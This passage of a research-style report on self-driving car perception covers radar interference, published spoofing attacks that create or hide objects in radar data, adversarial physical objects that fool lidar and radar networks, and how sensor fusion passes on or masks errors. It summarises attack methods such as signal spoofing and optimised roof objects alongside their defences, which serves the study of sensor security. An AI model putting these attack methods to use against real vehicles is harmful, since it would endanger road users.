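Another car's radar can also produce false objects or hide real ones. Its signal reaches the receiving radar directly, whereas an echo travels out and back. If two identical radars face each other 50 m apart, the signal each receives from the other is about 3,000 times as strong as the echo from an ordinary car at that distance.

The effect depends on the relative timing of the two chirps. With the earlier example of a 1 GHz chirp lasting 50 microseconds, an identical chirp arriving 0.4 microseconds after the start of the radar's own looks like an echo from 60 m. To produce a phantom within about 110 m, the other chirp must arrive no more than 0.75 microseconds after that start, which happens by chance about 1.5% of the time. The timing must then hold from one chirp to the next.

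More often, the other radar's frequency rises at a different rate. The two frequencies then cross, and the radar picks up a short burst of interference. The Fourier transform spreads this burst over all distances, which raises the background noise. If the noise rises tenfold, the range at which the radar can detect a given object falls by 44%. Interference therefore tends to make the radar miss objects, especially those with weak echoes, more often than it creates phantoms.

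*Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (2026) describes current interference as manageable because relatively few cars have radar. In its scenarios with more radars on the road and several on each car, range and detection probability fell substantially. The most robust remedy it examined was time-frequency coding, which varies when and at which frequencies each radar transmits.

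Radars can also respond to interference from one another. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies* (2026) simulated highway traffic with two methods that need no coordination between cars. In one, each radar listens during pauses and changes frequency if necessary. In the other, it estimates interference from collisions between chirps while transmitting. Listening first was more robust when bandwidth was plentiful, and detecting collisions worked better when it was scarce.

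Bandwidth is scarce partly because finer range resolution requires more of it. Automotive radars use the band from 76 to 81 GHz, which five radars sweeping 1 GHz each would fill. Twenty-five would fit if each swept only 200 MHz, but their range resolution would worsen from 15 cm to 75 cm, and the beats from a pedestrian and a truck half a metre behind would merge.

### Deliberate false echoes

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Early attacks changed the distance a radar measured but not the speed, so software could detect the contradiction, such as an object getting closer without any Doppler shift.

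Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, made a radar detect a fake car ahead whose distance and speed matched. The car appeared to brake at 10 m/s², and its distance fell from 60 m to zero in about 3.5 seconds. Checking that distance and speed match is therefore not a sufficient defence. However, the researchers sent the signals through cables instead of the air and knew the radar's settings in advance.

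Later work relaxed these conditions. In *mmSpoof* (2023), Vennam, Jain and colleagues falsified both distance and speed on commercial radars in driving scenarios. Their method alters the reflection of the radar's own signal, so the attacker doesn't have to synchronize with the radar. According to UC San Diego's *mmSpoof* (2023) page, an attacker driving ahead could appear closer than they are, causing the car behind to brake suddenly. Altered reflections can be recognized, and in *Toward Spoofing-Resilient and Communication-Integrated MmWave Radar Sensing*, Qian and Pathak (2025) reliably detected fake objects of this general kind in field tests at 77 GHz.

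*MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the radar's settings. Its black-box attack estimates them while the radar is operating. Duke University's *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate* explains that small errors matter because a slightly mistimed signal puts the false object in the wrong place.

According to Hunt and colleagues, attacks before MadRadar had succeeded only in adding false objects. TechRadar's *Ghost in a car shell* reports that MadRadar could create a phantom car, hide a real one, or make a real car seem to change direction. In general, a signal can hide a car without cancelling its echo. If the signal raises the noise around the echo, it also raises the CFAR threshold there, and the echo may then fall below the threshold.

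Direction is harder to falsify than distance, because the phase differences between the radar's antennas normally indicate the attacker's real direction. *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Zhou and Yan, 2025) describes GhostRadar, an attack that placed false objects at chosen distances and angles in a simulator, with average errors of 0.45 m and 2.67 degrees.

Xiao and colleagues call this precise, which is fair at short range. An error of 2.67 degrees shifts an object by less than a metre at 20 m. At 37 m the shift is half a lane, so an object aimed at the middle of the lane could appear on the lane line, and at 100 m it is 4.7 m, more than a lane. On a real road, stray reflections and the movement of both vehicles would probably add to these errors.

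### Deceiving the radar or the network

These experiments mainly show that a radar can measure a false distance, speed or direction, not that a neural network processing its data would report a car. Older driver-assistance software can track a single strong echo as a vehicle. A network such as RADE-Net has learned how a whole car's echoes spread over distance, speed and height, so it might not classify a false echo with a single speed and no vertical extent as a car. The lidar experiments give some reason not to assume either outcome, since injected points didn't fool Apollo's network until researchers optimized their arrangement, while a simple copy of a distant car fooled other detectors.

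The network can also fail when the radar works correctly. TileMask, an attack published in 2023, uses reflections from physical objects to make a radar network miss a vehicle. These reflections are real, so checking whether a signal is authentic wouldn't help against the attack.

The effect of a false radar detection depends on what the driving software requires before it acts. According to the NTSB, a moving object detected by radar alone can trigger a collision warning on the Ford Mach-E, but emergency braking requires combined radar and camera data. A false echo in that car would therefore be more likely to set off a warning than to cause the sudden stop that UC San Diego describes.

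## Physical objects that mislead lidar and radar networks

An adversarial object is a physical object that someone has shaped, coloured or placed so that a detector errs. It transmits no signal and only changes what the sensor's own signal reflects off. Varied pulse timing and pulse fingerprints don't help against it, because the echoes are genuine. In most of the experiments below, the sensor measured the object correctly and the network misinterpreted the measurements.

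### How researchers search for a shape

*Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states the problem generally. P is a recorded point cloud, M is the shape of an object, G(P, M) is the same point cloud with the object added, and f is the detector. The attacker searches for the M that minimizes the average of L(f(G(P, M))) over many recordings, where L is high when the detector confidently finds the target. Averaging matters because an object that worked from only one viewpoint would fail as soon as the car moved.

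The search also has to produce an object that someone could build. Researchers usually limit the object's size and penalize jagged surfaces, though Cheng and colleagues consider these limits a poor measure of whether an object is feasible in practice.

Software evaluates a shape by tracing the lidar's beams and adding a point wherever one hits the object. A white-box search then uses the network's internals to calculate which changes to the surface would lower the confidence score. A black-box search tries many shapes and keeps the ones that lower the score most. Both searches must lower the scores of all the overlapping boxes that the detector proposes for a car, because if only the best box's score fell, the overlap filter would keep the next-best box.

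### Objects on a car's roof

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), an early attempt, 3D-printed an object designed to go undetected. Apollo's lidar software missed it in all 36 frames recorded from a moving car. The software also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18 frames, so the object's shape accounts for only part of the result.

A year later, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed an object that hides a car from lidar detectors when placed on its roof, described in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*. They tested it only in simulation, by adding its lidar points to KITTI recordings. It hid about 80% of the cars that PIXOR, a detector some of the same researchers had developed, would otherwise have found. A sphere of the same size had little effect. Objects designed against PointPillars hid 58% of cars from it, and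 those designed against PointRCNN hid 32%. The attack on PointRCNN almost never worked when the car was close to the lidar, but it worked more often at greater distances. PointRCNN proposes a box for every point, so the object has to suppress many boxes to hide a nearby car.

Objects that hid cars from one detector didn't always hide them from another. Objects designed against PointPillars hid 55% of cars from PIXOR, but those designed against PIXOR hid only 8% from PointPillars. Even when two copies of PIXOR differed only in the random start of their training, objects designed against one copy hid 54% of cars from the other, and the rate in the reverse direction was 74%.

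Tu and colleagues also tested ordinary roof loads. An unmodified sofa hid 23% of cars, and an unmodified canoe hid 27%. Slightly reshaping the objects raised these rates to 69% and 60%. Unusual cargo can therefore cause missed detections without an attacker, probably because few cars in the training data carry any.

This also makes the problem easier to correct. When Tu and colleagues put random shapes on cars' roofs during training, the attack's success rate against PIXOR fell from 77% to 14%, even though they designed a new object to attack the retrained network. Average precision on normal data rose slightly, from 74.4 to 74.9. Retraining against injected phantoms worked much less well for Sun and colleagues, probably because their phantoms looked like real cars that were mostly hidden. Learning to detect a car with a strange roof load doesn't conflict with anything else the network has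 learned, because the object is still a car.

### A common test for roof objects

These studies used different detectors and measures, and few published their code. Cheng and colleagues therefore built an open-source test that covers several ways of designing an object, and applied it to five detectors. They report the share of average precision that each detector lost. The table compares a plain sphere on the roof with an object from one of their own white-box methods, using KITTI recordings. The "From above" figures do not account for the height of the boxes.

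| Detector | Sphere, 3D boxes | Designed object, 3D boxes | Sphere, from above | Designed object, from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26% | 44% | 7% | 23% |
| PointRCNN | 15% | 35% | 10% | 24% |
| PV-RCNN | 22% | 32% | 7% | 14% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11% | 30% | 1% | 15% |
| SECOND | 10% | 17% | 1% | 8% |

Much of the loss in 3D probably comes from boxes that are too tall. If a roof object leads the detector to draw a 2.2 m tall box around a 1.5 m tall car, the IoU is at most 0.68, and the car counts as missed even though the detector found it. The bird's-eye-view scores reflect the danger better, and they fell by less than a quarter on every detector.

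Cheng and colleagues then tested the objects in recordings from the driving simulator CARLA. For PV-RCNN, Voxel R-CNN and SECOND, putting the plain sphere on the roof reduced detection performance about as much as the objects designed on KITTI did, so the object's shape hardly mattered. The shape did matter for PointPillars. In simulated drives where another car cuts in, its mAP was 0.61 with no object, 0.58 with a sphere and 0.33 with a designed object.

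Objects designed without access to the target network's internals were often no more effective than a sphere. Those designed against PV-RCNN lowered the other detectors' scores by about as much as a sphere did, with a difference of no more than about a percentage point. Objects designed against PointRCNN worked much better on PointPillars. In one test, such an object cut PointPillars' 3D score by 57%, compared with 44% for an object designed against PointPillars itself.

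The physical evidence is thin. Cheng and colleagues printed one object, put it on a small car and showed that the effect carried over to a real lidar, but they give no success rate. They conclude that simulation can effectively replace physical tests, but one demonstration can't establish that. They also set the brightness of every point to zero, although many detectors use it.

### Pedestrians carrying everyday objects

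In *OBJVANISH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied whether the things people carry can hide them from lidar detectors. They first tested six detectors, including SAFDNet (2024), on simulated pedestrians in CARLA. Depending on the scene and the detector, 76% to 96% of ordinary pedestrians were detected, but only 10% to 38% of those combined with objects such as boxes and umbrellas. Removing some of a pedestrian's lidar points or changing the points' brightness generally had less effect.

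The researchers then automated the search using a program that generates 3D models from written descriptions. This white-box search adjusts the description of what the person is carrying, and how, to lower a detector's confidence. When they restricted the search to 13 real objects, volunteers could reproduce the results without 3D-printing anything.

Li and colleagues ran the physical tests on a test field for self-driving cars, using a stationary vehicle and a 128-beam lidar. One volunteer walked towards the vehicle carrying the objects in ten different arrangements. The six detectors missed the volunteer 82% to 91% of the time. When the volunteer walked across the lidar's view instead, the miss rate fell to between 72% and 83%. With 32 beams, the rate rose to between 91% and 96%, as expected if extra points help a detector recognize an unusual outline. The only lidar they name is the 128-beam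 one, so they may have thinned its data in software to get the 32-beam results.

An attack succeeded only if no predicted box reached an IoU of 0.1 with the person, so a slightly misplaced box still counted as a detection. But the paper reports no miss rate for the same volunteers without the objects, even though the detectors in simulation had missed up to a quarter of ordinary pedestrians.

Much of the effect may also not depend on the search. When Li and colleagues chose the descriptions at random, the attack succeeded 71% of the time on average across the six detectors. Running the full search against PointRCNN raised this to 88%. If random combinations of everyday objects hide most pedestrians, the detectors have a general problem with people carrying things. All six had trained on KITTI, with some further training on data from the tests. Adding more people with luggage and umbrellas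 to the training data might help, as random roof loads did for PIXOR, but Li and colleagues didn't try this.

Unlike attacks that use an outside laser to remove the pedestrian's points, this attack leaves them in place. A person carrying a large box still produces a cluster of points in the road, and software that only groups nearby points, as Autoware did in the 2025 spoofing tests, could register an obstacle. None of these experiments tested that; they measured only whether the network drew a bounding box of the right class.

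### Phantom cars from gaps in the point cloud

A car blocks the lidar's view of the ground behind it, which leaves a gap in the point cloud. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) call this gap a shadow. In *Invisible but Detected*, they showed that flat material that returns almost no laser light to the sensor can create a similar gap and make a network report a car on an empty road.

The cause appears to be how people labelled the training data. KITTI's labellers could see camera images as well as point clouds, and they drew boxes around cars that the lidar had barely registered. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 had no lidar points and about a tenth had ten or fewer. A network has to rely on the surroundings of such a car to find it.

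Kobayashi and colleagues tested this explanation. PointPillars was vulnerable when trained on KITTI, but not when trained on nuScenes or on a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which label only objects with lidar points. Because those datasets also differ from KITTI in other ways, the researchers relabelled KITTI using a rule similar to that of nuScenes and retrained the detector. The attack became much less effective. This is stronger evidence than *ATLAS* offers for its theory about pasted objects, because only the labels changed. However, labelling objects without lidar points helps software keep track of a car that briefly disappears behind another.

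The attack was black-box, but it assumed that the attacker could run a similar detector and knew which lidar the car had. In simulation, PointPillars detected a phantom car almost every time at distances of 11 to 21 m, with similar results in five street scenes. The voxel detector SECOND-IoU did so at 8 to 23 m. PointRCNN never detected one. It builds its boxes from points it has classified as part of an object, and a gap contains no points.

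For the physical tests, Kobayashi and colleagues placed a stationary lidar at five distances from the material and recorded 50 frames at each.

| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The phantom appeared over a shorter range than in simulation, especially with SECOND-IoU. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to noise in real measurements. In simulations of three lidar models, the phantom appeared at different distances because their beams land on the ground in different patterns. At 60 km/h, a car would cross the zone from 21 to 11 m in about 0.6 seconds, or six frames of a typical lidar. That might be too short for tracking software to confirm an obstacle, but if the car braked, the phantom would last longer.

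These success rates are for a confidence threshold of 0.1, the software's default. A carmaker would probably set a higher threshold, which might filter out some of the phantoms. Water droplets on the material spoiled the effect. Puddles can leave gaps in a point cloud too, but Kobayashi and colleagues didn't test whether those gaps cause phantom cars.

The result complicates the explanation by Sun and colleagues that detectors recognize a car by its own points and ignore its surroundings. PointPillars evidently uses the surroundings, at least after training on KITTI. It treats a gap as a sign of a car, but it can still detect a car from the car's points when the expected gap is missing.

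A simple check can catch these phantoms because their boxes are nearly empty. Kobayashi and colleagues discarded every box with too few points above the ground. With suitable settings, this removed the phantom from all 111 frames they tried and barely changed average precision on KITTI. A strict setting can also discard real cars, presumably mostly distant ones.

### Hiding a car from a radar network

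Zhu, Miao and colleagues made the first attack of this kind on a radar network in *TileMask* (2023). They attached two passive objects to a parked car and drove a radar towards it from 20 m to 2 m away, ten times in each of four places. The network, RODNet, takes a series of range-azimuth maps and outputs the position and class of each road user. It missed the car in 5% of 2,243 frames without the objects and in 93% of 2,316 frames with them. Leaving out the frames in which RODNet would have missed the car anyway barely changes the attack's 93% success rate.

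The car stayed hidden in every frame recorded from more than 8 m away. On a typical approach, RODNet detected it in only 4 of 58 frames, mostly at the end. The tests started at 20 m, though, so they don't show whether the objects would work at highway braking distances.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to how a radar echo forms. Each small part of the car's surface returns a wave with its own strength and phase, and the radar receives the sum. At 10 m, a radar with eight antennas can only separate echoes at least about 2.5 m apart, which is more than the width of a car. The echoes from across the back of the car therefore merge, and the strongest dominate the network's input.

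In one analysis, RODNet's output depended mostly on a few small areas of the car's surface, generally near those with the strongest echoes. Changing the echoes from these areas was enough to stop the network from recognizing the car. PointPillars and SECOND have a similar weakness because they rely most on the points along a car's outline.

The pattern of echoes mattered more than the amount of reflecting surface. Two simple reflectors attached at random had a success rate of 7%, barely above the rate at which RODNet missed the car without them. Optimizing their size, position and angle raised this to 30%, far below the final design's 93%.

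### Do transmitted signals fool radar networks?

Zhu and colleagues also claim that earlier attacks, which transmitted signals at the radar, changed its raw measurements without fooling a network. They base this on a test of one such attack, which adds a strong false echo so that simple software reports the false object instead of the real one. They added a software-generated version of the signal to the radar data. RODNet still found the car in 85% of frames, probably because the false echo left the car's own pattern intact.

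This result is useful, but it covers only one way of hiding a car. It doesn't show whether a transmitted signal could make a network report an object that isn't there, or what would happen if an attack hid the real echo in noise, which would disturb the car's pattern.

TileMask, by contrast, may not work on radar software without a neural network, according to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing. A CFAR filter doesn't need to recognize a car, so it might still detect the parked one, although a later filter for stationary objects could then discard it.

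### How far the radar results carry over

The main TileMask test was a white-box attack, in which Zhu and colleagues knew the network and had a 3D model of the car, but they didn't design the objects for the four test locations. When they moved the same objects to a different real sedan, the success rate was 88%. In simulation, it was 85% and 89% on two other sedans but 38% on an SUV, whose shape produces a different pattern of echoes. In a separate physical test with objects designed for a person, RODNet's detection rate for a pedestrian fell from 89% to 5%.

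Objects designed against RODNet also worked on three other radar networks, with success rates of 50%, 65% and 72%. An attacker might therefore not need to know which network a car uses. But all these networks detect objects from range-azimuth maps. A network such as RADE-Net, which also receives speed and height, might rely on other parts of the echo. Nobody appears to have tested a network of that kind against such objects.

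Zhu and colleagues retrained RODNet to depend less on the few important areas by varying the strength of the echoes from those areas and penalizing the network for relying on them too heavily. In simulation, this cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 34%. When the other three networks were retrained the same way, the attack still succeeded 30% to 46% of the time. They don't report how the retraining affected accuracy in normal traffic.

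No independent team appears to have repeated the road tests. Researchers have since proposed other defences. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) cites one of them, mmGuard, a countermeasure against physical attacks on radar. Two of the TileMask researchers also worked on a lidar defence designed to run while the car is driving, described in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Adding other sensors is a more obvious remedy, but Zhu and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine objects to deceive cameras, lidar and radar at once.

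## How sensor fusion passes on, hides or corrects errors

A phantom or missed object in one sensor's data affects driving only if sensor fusion fails to correct the error. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) sorts fusion systems into three types. In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software merges the detectors' bounding boxes. In feature-level fusion, a network merges the sensors' feature maps before it detects objects. In cascaded fusion, one sensor's detector proposes regions, and the software examines the other sensors' data only in those regions.

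Two examples help to compare fusion methods. In the first, spray from a truck makes the lidar detector report a car 20 m ahead in an empty lane. In the second, the lidar detector misses a dark car stopped 60 m ahead because the car returns too few points. The camera has a clear view in both cases.

### Merging finished boxes

Decision-level software must first work out which boxes describe the same object. A camera measures direction well, but a single image gives only an estimate of distance. If that estimate is 10% too high for a car 60 m away, the camera's box lies 6 m behind the lidar's, and the software may count one car as two.

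It then combines the scores. A simple method treats each score as a probability and multiplies the odds, which is correct if the sensors err independently and an object was equally likely to be present or absent before either sensor's data came in. Suppose the lidar detector gives the phantom a score of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) and the camera detector gives it 0.1 (1 to 9). The combined odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 removes the phantom. If the dark car scores 0.2 from lidar and 0.9 from the camera, the combined probability is 0.69, so the car stays in the output and fusion has corrected both of the lidar detector's errors.

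If the lidar had scored the phantom higher, at 0.95, the combined probability would have been 0.68 and the phantom would have survived fusion. This would be an inherited error, a single sensor's mistake that fusion passes on. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues likewise say that a false detection gets past fusion only if it dominates the fused result.

The calculation also needs the low scores, but many detectors output only boxes that score above a threshold. The fusion software then receives no lidar box for the dark car and can't distinguish lidar data showing an empty road from the lack of a usable view.

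### Merging features

Feature-level networks often place camera and lidar features on a shared ground grid. *SARFusion* (2026) points out that this still relies on estimating depth, because a pixel gives only a direction. In the spray example, the cells 20 m ahead contain lidar features typical of a car and camera features typical of an empty road. The network's learned weights determine which prevails. Ordinary driving data contains few such contradictions, so training does little to teach the network how to resolve them.

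The dark car is difficult for another reason. Its camera features are strong, but there are few lidar points to show its distance. The network may therefore spread the features over cells from 50 to 70 m away, and the score in each cell may be too low for a detection. LoGoNet, the lidar-camera network in the *ATLAS* tests, made both kinds of error.

Developers still favour feature-level fusion because it is usually more accurate in normal conditions. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, report an mAP on nuScenes of 65.5% for a lidar detector alone, 66.7% for a decision-level combination and 67.3% to 72.1% for four feature-level detectors. One likely reason is that feature-level fusion can combine weak evidence. If an object scores just below the threshold in both the lidar and the camera detector, decision-level software receives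 no box, but a feature-level network can still use the weak signals from both sensors.

### Proposing regions first

In a cascade that starts with lidar, the phantom produces a region 20 m ahead. The software then examines that part of the image, finds empty road and can discard the region. The dark car produces no region, so the software never looks for it in the image, even though it is plainly visible there. Improving the camera network would not help find the car, because the whole system misses every object that the lidar misses.

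Using the camera to propose objects first reverses this. The image shows no sign of a car in the spray, so the system never considers the phantom. The camera network proposes a region around the dark car, and a handful of lidar points may then be enough to measure its distance. But if the camera network misses an object, such as a pedestrian on an unlit road, the system misses it too, however many lidar points the object returns.

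Real designs often mix these types. *SARFusion* notes that TransFusion, one of the four feature-level detectors above, refines lidar proposals with image features. This makes TransFusion partly a cascade.

### Failures that leave no trace

In a masked failure, the camera makes up for the lidar's miss, so the car's output is correct but contains no sign that the lidar failed. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) notes that fusion methods built to tolerate degraded sensors generally mask the degradation but do not identify the faulty sensor or the kind of fault.

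A single miss that fusion masks does no harm, but if the fault persists, the car keeps driving with less protection than its designers assumed. With decision-level fusion, software can compare the separate lists of boxes to find such a fault. A feature-level network outputs only one list, so finding the fault requires additional software that examines the sensors or their features.

### Accepting either sensor or requiring both

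Even when both sensors work properly, designers have to choose how much agreement to require between them. Suppose a lidar detector misses 2% of objects and reports a phantom object in 1% of empty places. A camera detector misses 5% of objects and reports phantoms in 3% of empty places, and all these errors are independent.

| Rule | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar alone | 2% | 1% |
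| Camera alone | 5% | 3% |
| Accept either sensor | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| Require both sensors | 6.9% | 0.03% |

If the software accepts a detection from either sensor, it misses an object only when both sensors miss it (0.02 × 0.05), but it raises a false alarm when either sensor does (1 − 0.99 × 0.97). If it requires both sensors to agree, it misses an object when either sensor does (1 − 0.98 × 0.95), but it raises a false alarm only when both do (0.01 × 0.03). Each rule makes one kind of error rarer than it would be with the better sensor alone, and the other kind more common. A lidar-first cascade in which the camera can only reject proposals has the same error rates as requiring both sensors to agree.

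The Ford Mach-E's emergency braking resembles the stricter rule because it relies on radar and camera together. In the Philadelphia crash, it didn't brake for a stopped car that probably only the radar had detected.

Under the first rule, if the lidar detector fails without anyone noticing, the share of missed objects rises fiftyfold, from 0.1% to the camera's 5%. The car still reports 95 of every 100 objects, so its output in everyday traffic looks almost normal, which masks the failure.

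With three sensors, a majority vote can reduce both kinds of error. In the presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, who head the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, show that if each sensor errs with a small probability ε, the vote errs with a probability proportional to ε². If the errors are independent, the exact probability is 3ε² − 2ε³, so with three sensors that are each wrong 2% of the time, the vote would be wrong 0.12% of the time.

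### When sensors fail together

Suppose instead that a shared cause, such as dense fog, blinds both the lidar and the camera in 0.5% of encounters, while their individual miss rates stay at 2% and 5%. In the other 99.5% of encounters, the lidar must then miss about 1.5% of objects and the camera about 4.5%. The probability that both miss is

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0151 × 0.0452 = 0.0057

Joint misses therefore rise from 0.1% to 0.57%, although each detector performs as well as before when tested alone. The shared cause accounts for nearly 90% of these joint misses. Halving each detector's other misses would lower the joint miss rate only to 0.52%.

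This is a common-cause failure, and such failures can also produce phantom objects. A mirrored façade can make a van appear behind the glass in both the lidar data and the camera image. If such effects cause false detections in both sensors in 0.1% of empty places, the false-alarm rate when both must agree rises from 0.03% to about 0.13%.

Cao and colleagues ran a camera detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar detector, TransFusion-L, on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. These data can be used to check whether real detectors miss objects independently. The fourth column below is the product of the two miss rates, which is the share of objects both would miss if their errors were independent.

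| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The number of objects that both detectors missed was nearly 50% higher than it would be if their misses were independent. Distance is one shared cause, since a faraway object covers few pixels and returns few lidar points. But the excess also appears within every distance band, so there must be other causes. Object size is probably one, as both detectors missed 46% of bicycles but only 23% of cars. Another is that the cameras and the lidar sit close together on the vehicle, so a van that hides a cyclist from one usually hides the cyclist from the other.

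The errors coincide, which matters more here than the miss rates. Those rates are far higher than a passenger would experience because they are based on single frames, include distant and mostly hidden objects, and count a box as a miss if it overlaps the true one too little. The overlap rule penalizes the camera's imprecise distances.

The sensors also complement each other. The camera alone found 8.6% of the objects and the lidar alone 22.4%. The camera's share was highest for small objects (16.8% for traffic cones, compared with 2.9% for trucks). It peaked at 10 to 30 m, where lidar points are sparser but the image is still sharp.

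Like bad weather and long distances, heat and gaps in training data may cause errors in more than one sensor's detections at once. Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined faults. They cite separate studies in which heat shifted the calibration of lidars and of radars, so both could drift in the same car on a hot day. Few of the test tools they review inject several faults at once. Camera and lidar networks may also fail on the same rare objects, because developers usually train both on the same labelled objects.

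*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) tested how strongly networks' errors are correlated when developers deliberately make the networks different, using small image-classification tasks such as recognizing handwritten characters. Even networks with different training data, designs and starting weights made errors with a correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.15 in the fog example above. If two detectors each miss 2% of objects and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both miss the same 1.2% of objects, 30 times as many as if their errors were independent.

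A training penalty could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different view of a 3D digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to match independent systems. Views of a digit resemble one another far more than a camera image resembles a radar map, so the figure of 0.6 probably overstates the problem for real sensors.

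### Averaging measurements that disagree

Fusion also has to combine measurements, such as two distances to the same car. The standard method, inverse-variance averaging, gives each measurement a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation. It is the most precise way to combine independent measurements that have no systematic error.

Suppose the lidar measures 20 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m and the radar measures 35 m with one of 0.5 m. The weights are 100 and 4, so the fused distance is

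(100 × 20 + 4 × 35) / 104 = 20.6 m

The fused estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√104, or 0.098 m, slightly lower than the lidar's alone. It looks precise, but if both sensors measured the same object, at least one measurement must be badly wrong. The formula doesn't show this because it computes the standard deviation from the sensors' stated precision, not their measurements. The standard deviation would still be 0.098 m if the radar had measured 20 m.

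A disagreement test detects the conflict by dividing the difference between the measurements by the standard deviation expected for that difference, √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51 m. The result here is 29. Software that flags anything above 3 would not average these two measurements. Tracking programs commonly apply such a test before they assign a measurement to an object.

The test result is 29 whichever sensor is wrong, so it can't show which one is. The lidar may have measured spray in front of a car that is 35 m away. The fused distance is then 14 m too short, and the self-driving car may brake needlessly. Or the car ahead may be at 20 m and the radar echo may have taken an indirect path, in which case the fused distance is off by a harmless 0.6 m. There may even be two cars. A camera estimate of 33 m, give or take 4 m, would support the radar, but only if the spray hadn't distorted the image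 too.

The test misses smaller conflicts. If the radar drifts until it measures 21.4 m, the test gives 2.7, which is below the limit of 3, and the software averages the two measurements as usual. A lower limit would catch the drift sooner but raise more false alarms. Even at a limit of 3, random noise in two working sensors would trigger the test about once in 370 comparisons, or every 37 seconds for one object tracked at ten frames per second.

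### How networks come to depend on one sensor

A feature-level fusion network learns how much to use each sensor by reducing its errors on the training data, instead of giving each sensor a fixed weight. If lidar gives accurate positions in nearly every training frame, the network can score well while learning little from the camera.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz illustrate this "shortcut learning" with a mathematical toy. Two inputs, standing for radar and lidar, each give the right answer except with probability ε. A third, standing for the camera, is equally reliable, but its answer is the product of three numbers, which is much harder to learn. A network trained on everything at once soon learns the two easy inputs. These alone can't get its error below ε, because when they disagree it can only guess:

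ε² + ½ × 2ε(1 − ε) = ε

To improve, the network has to learn to use the camera, but it already gets most training examples right, so it has few errors left to learn from. If its error rate is ε, learning to use the camera takes about 1/ε times as long as it would with the camera alone. With ε at one in a thousand, a majority vote of three separately trained networks would be wrong about three times in a million, while the joint network's error rate would stay at one in a thousand for most of its training.

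The toy example shows that the problem can occur, but not how severe it is in a car, and Mobileye sells the alternative. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), which Shalev-Shwartz co-wrote, reports a similar problem in an experiment where a network had to combine judgements about several images. When trained only on the final answer, the network succeeded with one or two images but failed with three. Training it on the individual judgements as well let it succeed with three, in an eighth as many steps.

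Research on fusion also describes networks that favour one sensor. *Modality Competition* (2022) gives a theory of why joint training can leave one input poorly learned, and *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) warns that fusion can even do worse than a single sensor. *LiteFusion* (2025) criticizes lidar-camera detectors for relying too heavily on lidar. In its experiments, however, feeding raw lidar points directly into a camera-based detector raised mAP by only 0.9 points. The favoured sensor evidently depends on which one the detector was designed around.

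Camera-radar networks usually rely more on the camera than on the radar. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, found that disturbing the images damaged the results much more than disturbing the radar points did. They attribute this to the networks' strong dependence on dense image features and to their filtering and down-weighting of sparse radar points. Giving radar less weight limits the harm from false echoes, but it also limits how much real echoes can correct the camera's errors.

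Dependence on a sensor can also spread its errors. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that corrupted data from one sensor can severely degrade what many networks extract from the other. The paper's method estimates each sensor's reliability while the car is driving and adjusts that sensor's influence accordingly.

Cao and colleagues instead calculated in advance a map of how often each sensor finds objects at a given distance, direction and density of lidar points. Engineers can inspect this map before the car drives, which they can't usefully do with learned weights. Adding it raised the mAP of TransFusion by 1.3 points and of BEVFusion by 1.1, but made no significant difference to GAFusion, which already adapts its fusion to the scene. The map contains no information about weather or light, so the network can't use it to rely less on the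 camera at night.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Companies building self-driving cars draw opposite conclusions from these problems. In August 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that lidar and radar make a car less safe because of "sensor contention", asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, 2025). He added that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

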